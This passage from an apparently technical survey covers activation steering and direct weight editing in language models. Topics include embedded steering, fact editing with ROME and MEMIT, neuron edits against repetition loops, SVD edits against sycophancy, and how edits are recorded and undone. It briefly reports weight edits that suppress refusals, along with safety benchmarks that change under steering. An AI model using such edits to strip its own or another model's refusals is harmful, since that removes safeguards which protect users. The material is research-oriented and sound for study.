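Most of the change in safety occurred at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96 per cent on every model. But before any steering, HarmBench success was much higher after training on hallucination data than after training on sycophancy data (61 per cent against 8 per cent on Llama). Much of the improvement may therefore come from undoing damage caused by the hallucination data.

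Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, HarmBench success rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, while compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5 to about 6.5. On the larger Qwen model, XSTest compliance rose from 42 to 59 per cent, while the StrongREJECT score fell from 67 to 61 and HarmBench ended where it began. Testers who each used a different benchmark could have reached opposite conclusions. Each result comes from a single training run without a confidence interval, so the small differences are weak evidence, but the large drops in the table are stronger evidence.

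Preventative steering hardly affects MMLU in either the audit or Chen and Arditi's work, but the two differ on how much that result can justify. Chen and Arditi took stable MMLU scores as a sign that the method was unlikely to harm performance, though only as far as MMLU measures it. In the audit, MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any Qwen sweep and 5 points on Llama, while refusals changed a great deal.

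The two studies also differ on how well the method suppresses the trait. Chen and Arditi returned hallucination to its original level at a strength of 1.25, whereas the audit still found scores of 70 per cent or more at a strength of 3. Differences in set-up may explain much of this gap. Chen and Arditi steered every layer and trained on new facts, while the audit steered one layer and trained on data designed to teach hallucination. Steering every layer at 1.25 is probably a much larger intervention than steering one layer at 3. Nobody has yet measured refusals with every layer steered, so the safety effects of the version that suppressed hallucination best are unknown.

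The audit does not show whether preventative steering is better than steering after training, because it applied post-training steering to the original models. Their trait scores were only 4 to 34 per cent, compared with 89 to 100 per cent after fine-tuning. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same training data, adjust their strengths until the trait is equally rare, and then measure refusals, capability and the quality of written replies.

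## When steering and a weight change are the same operation

For some kinds of steering, an engineer can compute new weights that produce the same activations as steering does, without a hook. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) call this embedded steering in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. They used it in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to suppress refusals and, separately, to make replies briefer.

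### Removing a direction by changing the weights

A matrix W that writes to the residual stream takes in a vector z, such as the activations of a layer's MLP neurons, and adds Wz to the stream. A hook that removes the component along a unit direction d from this contribution computes Wz − d(dᵀWz). Both terms end in z, so

Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

The engineer can therefore store W′ = W − ddᵀW and delete the hook. The result is the same for every z, apart from rounding, and the model runs at its original speed.

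We can reuse d = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier examples with a two-neuron MLP whose columns in W are (2, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). The column (2, 1) has a component of 2 along d, so the edit subtracts 2d and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The column (−0.8, 0.6) has no component along d, so the edit doesn't change it. If the neurons' activations are 3 and 1, the original matrix outputs (5.2, 3.6), whose component along d is 6. A hook would subtract 6d from that output and leave (1.6, −1.2), which is the same vector the edited matrix outputs directly.

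This keeps d out of one matrix's contribution. To keep d out of the whole stream, the engineer has to edit everything that writes to the stream. Glass and colleagues list the attention and MLP output matrices and the token embedding, which supplies each token's starting vector. Some models also normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream, and the edit has to account for that.

A factor a between 0 and 1 removes only part of the component, and a plus sign strengthens it instead:

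W′ = W − a·ddᵀW (suppression)

W′ = W + a·ddᵀW (amplification)

With a = 0.5, the component of 6 in the example becomes 3 or 9.

For partial changes, a hook matches the weight edit only if it acts on what each block writes, not on the running stream. A hook that amplifies the running stream by 20 per cent at each of 32 layers would multiply a component present from the start by 1.2³², or about 342. The weight edit multiplies each contribution by 1.2 only once. An engineer who tunes the coefficient *a* with a hook on the running stream and then uses the same value in the weight edit will therefore get a different model. Full removal avoids this problem because it leaves no component to multiply.

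The choice of a also affects how easily someone can undo the edit. After partial suppression, anyone who knows d and a can recover the original matrix as W′ + (a / (1 − a))ddᵀW′. Full removal (a = 1) erases dᵀW, so restoring the matrix requires the original file or a saved copy of dᵀW, which holds one number per column.

### Why amplification cannot create a feature

Glass and colleagues found their brevity direction by comparing prompts that elicit long answers with prompts that ask for a very brief summary. Amplifying this direction multiplies the matrix's existing output along d, whereas an offset pushes every activation the same way. If the matrix writes nothing along d for some input, the edit doesn't change that, however large a is. In the two-neuron example, an input that activates only the neuron with the column (−0.8, 0.6) gets the same output as before. A negative component along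 d becomes more negative, so amplifying brevity could lengthen some replies.

The brevity test suited amplification well. It used 300 prompts designed to elicit long explanations, each followed by an instruction to be very brief, so the model had a request for brevity to represent and the edit could strengthen the model's response to it. Mean reply length across the five models fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. This is good evidence that the edited models follow the instruction more strongly, but it doesn't show whether they would be brief without being asked.

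An engineer also can't simply choose a large a. In preliminary tests, amplifying with a = 1 in every layer produced degenerate text. Glass and colleagues instead searched for per-layer strengths that shortened replies while changing the model's predictions as little as possible. A later section covers how well these embedded changes survive further training.

### Why an offset needs a bias term

Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", but *Why Steering Works* treats adding a steering vector as a change to the model's parameters. Both can be true because Glass and colleagues are discussing the matrix W, while the parameters in *Why Steering Works* include a bias b, a stored vector that a layer adds to its output whatever the input.

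A matrix alone cannot reproduce an offset. When z is zero, W′z is zero for every possible W′, but the offset still has to add αd. With a bias, the change is simple:

Wz + b + αd = Wz + (b + αd)

The engineer stores b + αd in place of b. GPT-2 has biases where its blocks write to the residual stream, but Llama models don't. An engineer can add these biases, but the serving software must then support the extra parameters. A bias acts on every token, so it cannot reproduce a hook that adds the vector only to tokens after the user's instruction.

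In a model without biases, a weight edit can approximate a bias if z has nearly the same component c along some unit vector u for every token. Changing W to W + (α/c)duᵀ then adds approximately αd each time. Language models do seem to have some directions along which activations are large and nearly constant. On tokens where the component differs from c, the edit adds the wrong amount of d.

### One formula for weight updates, LoRA and steering

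*Why Steering Works* puts weight updates, LoRA and steering into one formula for a layer with input h:

h_next = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

ΔW and Δb are the changes to the matrix and the bias, and m₁ and m₂ set their strengths. The last column below gives the number of values each method sets for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with a LoRA rank of 8.

| Method | What it adds to the layer's output | Values to set |
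|---|---|---|
| Local weight update | m(ΔWh + Δb) | 16,781,312 |
| LoRA | mBAh | 65,536 |
| Steering with an offset | mΔb | 4,096 |

Of these additions, only the offset does not depend on h. Removing a direction is usually called steering, but the change it makes depends on h, so it belongs with the weight updates, with ΔW = −ddᵀW.

*Why Steering Works* also tests whether the methods respond alike as their strength increases. It steers one layer of Gemma-2-9B and one of Qwen-2.5-7B towards concepts or personality traits. For each question there are two prepared answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives them probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

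preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.010, and steering lowers the probability of the answer with the concept to 0.009 and that of the other to 0.001. Preference rises from 0 to 2.2 because the answer with the concept is now nine times as likely as the other. Utility falls from −3.9 to −4.6 because the combined probability of the two answers has halved.

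All three methods produced similar curves. Preference rose roughly in a straight line at low strengths and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength, fell as the strength grew in either direction, and then settled at a lower level. Moving a correction from a hook into the weights therefore probably won't remove the trade-off by itself. But the methods may still differ in how much utility they lose for a given gain in preference. The utility score counts only the two prepared answers, so it can also fall when a model switches to an equally good reply in different words.

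### Spreading a vector over chosen components

Moving steering into the weights also lets an engineer vary its strength between components. Steer2Edit, the method of Sun and colleagues, does this for individual attention heads and MLP neurons. It first calculates a steering vector as the difference between an attention or MLP block's mean outputs on replies with and without the behaviour. It then scores each component by the cosine similarity g between the steering vector and the component's average output. A component with a positive score usually pushes towards the behaviour, and one with a negative score usually pushes against it.

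The edit strength λ depends on this score:

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / c

The settings t and c control how many components change and by how much. With t = 0.2 and c = 0.8, a component with g = 0.5 gets a strength of 0.375, and one with g = −0.4 gets −0.25. A component with g = 0.1 stays unchanged because it is below the threshold t. Steer2Edit needs no training because it calculates these strengths and the rank-one edits directly from formulas.

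Steer2Edit's edits are closely related to embedded steering. The method adds λd(dᵀW) / ‖dᵀW‖ to a component's matrix W, where d is the steering vector scaled to length 1. This equals a·ddᵀW with a = λ / ‖dᵀW‖, so the method is amplification or suppression with a different a for each component. The limit on amplification also applies, because a component that writes nothing along d for some input will still write nothing along it after the edit.

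Sun and colleagues found that, at equal performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit did on average 17.2 per cent better than the strongest steering baseline on safety, 9.8 per cent better on truthfulness and 12.2 per cent better at shortening a model's reasoning. The gains probably come from Steer2Edit leaving unrelated components alone, which a vector added to the whole stream cannot do.

These gains are measured only against steering. Sun and colleagues compare Steer2Edit with fine-tuning in a checklist of properties. Both Steer2Edit and fine-tuning, including LoRA, leave a standard model that needs no extra computation to run. Sun and colleagues credit only Steer2Edit with needing no training, showing which components changed and achieving a better trade-off between the target behaviour and general performance. The checklist doesn't show how large any advantage is, so someone with good training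 examples should still test an adapter against Steer2Edit.

### Where the equivalence ends

A removal can be built into the weights exactly because the matrix that writes to the residual stream is linear. The equivalence is only approximate when a change has to pass through a nonlinear part of the model. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared small changes to an MLP's input with small changes to its weights. The effects had the same form except for one term that came from changing the MLP's output matrix. Steering before the MLP cannot supply this term, but steering after it can.

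This holds only for small changes, since the error grows roughly with the square of their size. The approximation is therefore little help with steering vectors as long as those Shih and colleagues needed.

Adila and colleagues also show that each method on its own cannot produce some functions, even when the steering can depend on the input. Suppose a block takes in a number x, computes F(x), and outputs the pair (x + F(x), 0), where F(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The task is to make the second number in the pair equal to x.

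For x = 2 the block outputs (4, 0), and for x = −2 it outputs (−2, 0). Linear steering after the block can copy a multiple of the first part into the second, but no single multiplier works for both inputs, because turning 4 into 2 takes 0.5 and keeping −2 as −2 takes 1. Changing the block's output weights can only add multiples of F(x), which is 0 when x = −2, so the second part stays at 0 there. Using both works, because the weight change can write F(x) separately and steering can then subtract it. There may be other ways to get the same result in a larger model, but the example shows that each method can make changes the other can't.

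On the benchmarks that Adila and colleagues used, trained steering applied at the end of each block came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning's average accuracy while training 0.04 per cent of the parameters. Training weights and steering together did up to 3.8 per cent better than either alone, but only with a constraint that stopped the two from learning the same directions. Like the ReFT results, these figures don't measure side effects.

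A weight change can also be converted into a steering vector. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, multiply a LoRA adapter by a strength s and measure how quickly each layer's activations change as s increases from zero. The average rate over a set of prompts becomes a steering vector. This vector omits any change that isn't proportional to s. If an activation changes by 2s + 0.5s², the vector supplies only the 2s, an error of about 2 per cent at s = 0.1 and 20 per cent at s = 1. Averaging adds a second error when the adapter affects some prompts more than others. If its effect is 4 on faulty inputs and 0 on equally many healthy ones, the vector adds 2 to both, which halves the correction on the faulty inputs and changes the healthy ones unnecessarily.

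Kunda and colleagues limit these errors by penalising such curvature and variation when they combine adapters. They report that the resulting vectors controlled single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods. An adapter trained to act selectively would still lose much of its selectivity, because a constant vector is the same for every input.

That loss may help explain why weight edits often generalised further than activation steering in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. The paper's method trains one small fine-tune to show a behaviour and another to show the opposite, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. Adding the difference to the model's weights could change traits such as sycophancy. A weight difference can affect each input differently, which gives it more ways to produce the behaviour in new settings, but also more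 ways to cause unwanted changes there.

Gated steering does not reduce to a linear matrix edit either, but a nonlinear part of the model can sometimes store it. Heyman and Vandeputte multiply a fixed vector by a gate, max(0, w·h + b). An MLP neuron with the same activation function does this too, using its input weights to compute the gate from h and its output weights as the vector. An engineer could in principle store both as one extra neuron. The copy would usually be approximate, because most current models use a different kind of neuron and normalise its input.

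### GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small model

In November 2026, a widely discussed experiment raised the question of whether a weight edit was really steering. Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B and asked it to improve the small model's mathematics. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, says the small model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and 85 of its 96 initial answers hit the 32,768-token limit.

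Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the model on practice problems up to 50 times, but it could not use gradient descent. It traced the loops to a repetition direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 wrote to the residual stream, and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition problems | 7.9% | 48.1% |
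| GSM8K, school maths | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, instruction following | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Maths answers cut off by the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Takehi and colleagues presented weight-space programming as a new way to change a model, in which a language model reads another network's weights and writes new ones directly. Wang and colleagues argued in a reply that the edit is equivalent to input-dependent steering. *Self-WSP* (2026), a study in which Qwen3.5-0.8B edits its own weights, supports their argument. It describes GPT-6's most effective edit as removing a direction computed from the model's activations.

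The algebra shows what the equivalence amounts to. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 1,024 numbers in each token's vector, according to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which repeats the experiment with Claude. The 131,072 changed weights would therefore fill exactly 128 neuron columns, whereas removing a direction from both matrices completely would change millions of weights. If Astra removed d from the columns of selected neurons, and neuron j has activation zⱼ and column wⱼ, then the edit changes the layer's output by

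−Σⱼ zⱼ(dᵀwⱼ)d

The direction is always d, and the strength depends on how active the selected neurons are. A hook that reads those activations could subtract the same vector, so Wang and colleagues' description would be correct. But any change to a matrix that writes to the stream adds an input-dependent vector, so "input-dependent steering" describes all such edits. The label is informative here because the changes appear to lie along a single direction with a known role.

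The equivalence concerns what the edit does. The more novel part of Takehi and colleagues' claim is how Astra found the edit, though even that may be of limited novelty. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, told the Hindustan Times that Astra had probably learned the skill from earlier experiments by people (*AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*).

The edit also seems to have let the small model use an ability it already had, since the model could hardly score well while most of its answers ran out of space. Takehi and colleagues checked this with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, and Astra's best edit raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent. They concluded that the method can remove obstacles but does not necessarily create new abilities.

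*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested similar edits on seven benchmarks and two sizes of Qwen3.5. On the 0.8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on new mathematics problems rose by 29.45 points. On the 9-billion-parameter model, an edit gained 29.69 points on the development problems but lost 0.35 on new ones, so a search over weight edits can evidently overfit the examples used to choose the edit too. Astra kept the original weights in 6 of 14 searches.

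Using a hook on the unedited model to subtract d from the selected neurons' output tests the steering explanation. If the hooked and edited models give answers that differ by more than rounding would explain, the edit must have changed something else too.

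## Editing chosen weights

An engineer must decide which weights to change and what their new values should be. Steer2Edit computes both from a steering vector. Other methods start from a fact the model should state, the neurons active when the model fails, or two short training runs.

### Rewriting a stored fact

Fact editing treats an MLP block as a memory. As Zhang and colleagues explain, each neuron's input weights, called a key, detect a pattern, and its output weights, called a value, write the matching information. ROME applies the same idea to the whole block. Its key k is the vector of all the neurons' activations at the last token of the subject's name, and its value is Wk, which the output matrix W adds to the residual stream.

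Suppose that a company called Acme has replaced its chief executive, Jones, with Smith. ROME runs the model on several texts that mention Acme and averages the keys to get k\*. It then uses gradient descent to find v\*, a block output that makes the model complete "The chief executive of Acme is" with "Smith". The new matrix has to turn k\* into v\* and change the output for other keys as little as possible. Meng and colleagues' solution of 2022 is

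W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The column vector v\* − Wk\* is the change required in the output for Acme. The rest of the formula is a row vector that sets how much of this change each input receives. C is the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of ordinary text, so it shows which neurons are often active and which are often active together.

Suppose a block has two neurons and C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the first neuron is usually more active. If k\* = (2, 1), the row vector is (0.25, 0.5). The key (2, 1) then receives the whole change, (2, −1) receives none, and (2, 0) receives half, even if it belongs to an unrelated company. A formula that ignored C would use the row vector (0.4, 0.2) and give 80 per cent of the change to (2, 0).

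MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues also published in 2022, inserts thousands of facts at once. The new keys form the columns of a matrix K, and the changes they need form the columns of R:

W′ = W + RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT also spreads the edit across several middle layers. Unlike ROME, it doesn't require each new fact to be stored exactly. For the single fact in the example, this formula supplies only two-thirds of the needed change. Multiplying C by a larger constant protects the old outputs better but makes the new facts less exact. The constant has no effect in ROME because it cancels out of the formula.

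### Has the model learned the fact?

Tests of a fact edit usually check whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, gives it when the question is reworded, such as "Who runs Acme?", and still gives the old answers about other companies. The first test can be very lenient, because some benchmarks count an edit as successful if the new answer, "Smith", becomes more likely than the old one, "Jones", even if the model would write neither name.

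These tests also leave out the consequences of the new fact. If a user asks what Smith does for a living, the key comes from Smith's name, so the edit to Acme's key may have no effect. If a user asks where Acme's chief executive was born, the model has to retrieve Smith early enough for later layers to look up the birthplace. Other weights may still connect Acme with Jones. Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). The editing methods failed to change related facts consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best scores. For a fact that changes often, a prompt or a searchable database is usually a better correction than an edit.

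Results also depend on how the test handles answers of several tokens. Many earlier studies gave the model the correct earlier tokens when scoring later ones, so an early mistake could not affect the rest. This help is not available in ordinary use, where the correct answer is not supplied. When Yang, Sun and colleagues removed this and other artificial help in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), single edits succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with more than 95 per cent in earlier reports. They also made edits one after another, as a company correcting facts over time would, and the methods they tested failed badly by 1,000 edits.

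The two-neuron example shows one way successive edits can interfere. If a second ROME edit uses the key (1, 2), its row vector is about (0.06, 0.47), so the first fact's key, (2, 1), receives 59 per cent of the second fact's change. A real block has thousands of neurons and much less overlap between most keys, but small errors can add up over many edits. Engineers should therefore retest earlier facts and general capability after each batch of edits.

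### Changing the neurons behind repetition loops

An edit doesn't have to add new knowledge. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Google's Gemma 4 models from repeating themselves in long lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41.

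The standard remedy is a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared. A penalty of 1.15 reduced repetition in several cases. But at 1.30, the E4B model could no longer write a particular Rust program properly, because code has to reuse the same words. In 22 of 30 attempts, it kept writing until it reached the length limit, and its syntax got worse along the way.

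To find candidate neurons, Lazaridis and colleagues recorded a looping reply and switched off the attention or MLP block in each layer in turn. They noted how this changed the probability p of the next token in the loop. In promising layers, they gave each neuron n the score

−Σ aₙ × (∂log p / ∂aₙ)

where aₙ is the neuron's activation and the sum runs over token positions. The score estimates how much log p would change without the neuron. If a neuron's activation is 2 at one position and the derivative is 0.3, the score is −0.6, so removing the neuron should cut the loop token's probability by almost half.

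They then edited the top-ranked neurons and let the model write complete replies. Each edit multiplied a neuron's column in the output matrix by a constant. Zero silences the neuron, a number above 1 strengthens it, and a negative number reverses its effect. In E2B, silencing the three neurons that most supported the loop left 4 of the original 13 loops, apparently because other neurons could sustain them. Reversing one neuron removed all 13. The 26B model sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts, so the edit to that model disabled three experts.

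| Gemma 4 model | Edit | Loops in 128 replies used to choose the edit | Loops in 96 new replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron × −0.8, another × 3 | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | Three neurons silenced | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons silenced | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
| 26B | Three of 3,840 experts disabled | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

The evidence is strongest for E4B, where the chosen edit left fewer loops than any of five random edits of the same size in the same layer. In the 26B model, the chosen edit did no better than the random ones. All the loops in the new replies came from reworded versions of four original prompts, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of task.

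The one-neuron edit was much less successful on the new replies than on the original prompts. It reduced loops only from 6 to 4, because it fixed five and caused three others. Adding the second neuron helped, but it had a side effect that counting loops would not reveal. On new requests for complete lists, E2B's answers covered 70 per cent of the items instead of 80, and fewer of them ended properly.

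The edit reduced exact repetition but couldn't supply missing facts. When Lazaridis and colleagues let the two larger models write more, the edited versions often kept correcting themselves about a fact, such as an episode title, without settling on an answer.

The search for neurons was also unreliable. When Lazaridis and colleagues analysed six more looping replies per model, the most influential layer never matched the one they had originally selected. In E2B, layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect on the loop token, but the best edits were in layers 10 and 12. They note that Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2023, when the best place to edit a fact was not always where the model seemed to store it. Engineers can use this kind of analysis to find edits to try, but they still have to test them on complete replies.

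Training removed more loops than editing in one model but fewer in another. On 400 prompts for Qwen3.5-4B, one detector found 181 loops before any change, 104 after an edit to 100 neurons, and none after training on 20,000 pairs of better and worse continuations. The trained model still finished only 189 replies on its own, not many more than the edited model's 166. Longer training brought some loops back and sharply lowered six of seven capability scores. On Gemma 4 E4B, the same training procedure produced only 2,080 pairs and left the number of loops at 18, whereas silencing three neurons had reduced it to 2. Editing may be more useful when good training data is scarce.

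Different edits can also relieve the same fault. GPT-6 Astra reduced looping in Qwen3.5-0.8B by removing an internal direction. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Claude Opus 5.5 instead changed how the model turns its last activation into token scores. It rescaled the final normalisation step, which makes the choice of tokens more random, as a higher sampling temperature does. It also adjusted the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The best of these edits raised MATH-500 accuracy from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent. Rescaling alone reached 21 to 22 per cent and accounted for nearly all of the gain in instruction following. An operator could probably get the improvement from rescaling by changing the temperature instead, so sampling settings are worth trying before weight edits.

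### Weakening one matrix to reduce sycophancy

Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, a paper presented at ICML 2026, selects the weights to change without first collecting examples of the fault. The method relies on singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures the input's component along the unit vector v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and writes the result along the unit vector u. The u vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v vectors. The dominant term has the largest σ. In ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, Noël found that weakening the dominant part of a single MLP matrix made the model less likely to adopt a user's false opinion.

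Reducing only σ₁, by a fraction a, gives W − a·u₁u₁ᵀW. This is the suppression formula from the previous section, except that the direction u₁ comes from the weights rather than from contrasting prompts.

In a companion paper, *Belief Without Justification*, Noël reports that the edit lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening the same direction raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral inputs, which is good evidence that the direction affects the behaviour. The edit failed on the eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3. Noël had predicted this failure because the model's singular values suggested that the behaviour was spread over many directions.

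The edit can also damage other abilities. Noël found that strong compression had nonlinear effects on capability, so the loss at a small dose does not predict the loss at a larger one. To limit the damage, Noël advises keeping the dose α far below 1/SNR, where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio computed from the layer's singular values. With an SNR of 5, for example, the dose should be far below 0.2. On Gemma 4 E2B, the edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning, so it does not always harm other abilities. But this result from one model does not show that the bound protects every ability in other models.

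These results come from forced-choice questions, where the model has to pick one of the given answers, so the edit still needs to be tested on written replies. It also needs a retention test in which the user is right, because a model that agreed less often in general would also look less sycophantic.

Other work locates sycophancy elsewhere. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer after the user questions it, and found that steering certain attention heads had the most influence. These heads attended more to the user's words of doubt. The findings may be compatible, since giving in to doubt is not quite the same as adopting a stated opinion. *A Few Bad Neurons* picked the 3 per cent of MLP neurons that best predicted sycophancy in two Gemma 2 models and fine-tuned only those. This matched or beat the best existing methods on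 four benchmarks. Unlike Noël's edit, which weakens one direction by a fixed amount, this method needs training data, but training can find a suitable change for each neuron.

### How a small edit can do great harm

Weakening a matrix's dominant directions is risky because much of a model's ordinary reasoning may depend on them. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, removed such directions to measure the damage. Their main edit changed the two matrices in each attention head that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. It set the largest 1 per cent of each matrix's singular values to zero, which means two values in a head with 128 directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, they made this edit in nine of the 32 layers.

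On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the edit lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 79.1 to 55.6 per cent, while a change of the same size in random directions lowered it only to 77.8 per cent. An edit's side effects therefore depend much more on what the model uses the changed directions for than on the edit's size.

On the base version of the model, the same kind of edit lowered the GSM8K score by 25.1 points but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by only 0.10. The edited model could still write fluent text, so a check of fluency alone would have missed the damage. In the study's wider tests, scores fell by only 3.5 points for instruction following and 1.9 for common sense, but by 11.8 for keeping track of who or what a text refers to. The edited model attended less to the tokens that a problem depended on and more often assigned a value to the wrong name or quantity.

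Shihab and colleagues also removed the top 1 per cent of directions from the MLP matrices of the same layers. The GSM8K score fell by 17.2 points, compared with 2.6 for random changes. Noël's edit works on the same kind of direction but only weakens it, and only in one matrix, so the damage should be much smaller. Anyone using the edit should still test the model on problems with written solutions, at both the chosen dose and the next higher one.

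### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

Contrastive weight steering lets training find the weights to change. Fierro and Roger introduced it in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. To reduce sycophancy, an engineer starts with a set of simple questions and has the model answer them under two system prompts, one that asks for sycophancy and one that asks for the opposite. After removing the system prompts, the engineer trains one copy of the model on each set of answers. If the resulting weights are θ₊ and θ₋, the direction in weight space is

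w = θ₊ − θ₋

and the corrected model has the weights

θ′ = θ₀ − s·w

Here θ₀ is the model to correct and s is the strength. Adding s·w instead would make it more sycophantic.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two training runs have in common. Suppose both runs increase a certain weight by 0.3 because all the answers are short, while sycophancy adds another 0.1 in the first run and its opposite subtracts 0.1 in the second. The weight then increases by 0.4 in the first run and 0.2 in the second. The difference is 0.2, which excludes the shared 0.3. As with steering vectors, any other consistent difference between the two sets of answers, such as length, also becomes part of w.

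Fierro and Roger used LoRA for both training runs. The difference between two rank-r adapters, w, has rank at most 2r, so the engineer can keep it as a separate adapter while testing different strengths and merge it later. The method is "targeted" in a looser sense than the neuron edits, because it changes the weights along a chosen direction that can reach every matrix the adapters cover.

Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with persona vectors, the steering vectors described in the section on adapters. They tested sycophancy on data that differed more from the training questions than the data in earlier steering studies. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on this data. Weight steering worked better, particularly at changing the content of an answer as well as its tone. It also controlled behaviour on unfamiliar inputs more strongly before general capability began to decline.

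Another experiment examined sycophancy learned during fine-tuning. The training problems asked for a greatest common divisor, and the user always suggested the correct answer, so a model could do well by copying the user. In the test, the user was always wrong, and weight steering again reduced sycophancy more than activation steering did. More generally, weight steering could reduce sycophancy after task-specific fine-tuning while preserving the gains on the task.

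The method also helped to restore refusals. The experimenters trained a model on GSM8K problems, which it should never refuse, and then asked it harmful questions written like school maths problems. Weight steering based only on examples of refusing openly harmful requests still made the model refuse the disguised ones, while activation steering based on the same examples didn't. Ordinary training on a mixture of maths problems and refusals also generalised surprisingly far, so it should be one of the baselines.

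The main comparison used only one of many activation methods, and a gated or learned version might have done better. Fierro and Roger also acknowledge that they tested side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions, which can miss damage to written answers. The evidence that weight steering generalises further is therefore better than the evidence that it causes fewer side effects.

### Keeping an edit recoverable

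An edited model file usually doesn't contain enough information to restore the original. Silencing a neuron, for example, erases its whole output column. The safest precaution is to keep the complete original file and its checksum. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it will almost certainly change if any number in the file changes.

For a small edit, an engineer can also save only the original values and their positions. The 131,072 weights that GPT-6 Astra changed in Qwen3.5-0.8B would take up about 0.26 megabytes at two bytes each. Saving the numerical difference is less reliable because of rounding. For example, bfloat16, a common format for weights, cannot distinguish 1.001 from 1. If an edit adds 1 to a weight of 0.001, the file stores 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 0 instead of 0.001. A bit-by-bit difference between the two files restores every value exactly.

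Undoing one edit from a series is harder, because each ROME edit is computed from weights that already contain the earlier ones. Removing the first edit can change the model's output for later edited facts whose keys overlap with the first edit's key. An engineer should instead restore the weights saved before the unwanted edit and recompute the later edits.

Shihab and colleagues recommend using edited models only with task-specific regression tests, a record of the edit that nobody can alter, and a way to restore the original model. The record should identify the original file, the changed weights and the software version. It should also include the test prompts, random seeds, length limit, sampling settings and the results of every test, including those that got worse. For the two-neuron edit to E2B, a record of loops alone would look excellent, and a later user would need the list-coverage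 results to see that the model now leaves more items out. Before release, the engineer should restore the original from the saved values and compare its checksum with the recorded one, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

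## How long the effect lasts

Durability is how much of a change in behaviour remains, so measuring it requires rerunning the behavioural tests. Comparing the edited weights with a saved record isn't enough, because later training can bring the old behaviour back while leaving the edit almost intact.

### What ends or weakens each correction

| Event | Steering hook | Separate adapter | Merged adapter or weight edit |
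|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Ends as soon as the hook goes | Ends when someone detaches it | Lasts until someone restores the old values |
| New model version | Needs a new direction and strength | Needs new training | Missing, unless the new version starts from the edited weights |
| Further training | Same vector, but different activations for it to act on | Same adapter, but different weights under it | The change may stay in the file while its effect fades |
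| Compression | Vector unchanged, but the model around it changes | Unchanged if it stays uncompressed | Rounding can erase small changes |
| Long conversations | Still active, but the strength may no longer fit | Still active, but its training examples may have been short | Still active, but its tests may have been short |

A steering direction computed on one version of a model may not correspond to the same behaviour in the next, and an adapter's matrices were trained to work with the old weights, even if they have the right shape for the new ones. An engineer who has kept the material behind the correction, such as the contrasting prompts, training examples and tests, can use it to rebuild the correction after checking that the new version still has the fault.

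A long conversation changes the model's activations, even though the hook and the weights stay the same. If a model has already asked three needless questions, having them in its context may make a fourth more likely, and an offset tuned on single requests may be too weak to prevent it. Faults can grow over many turns, as in the conversation that Lu and colleagues replayed, so a durability test should include the same request at the start of a conversation and again after, say, 10 and 30 turns.

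### Brevity after further training

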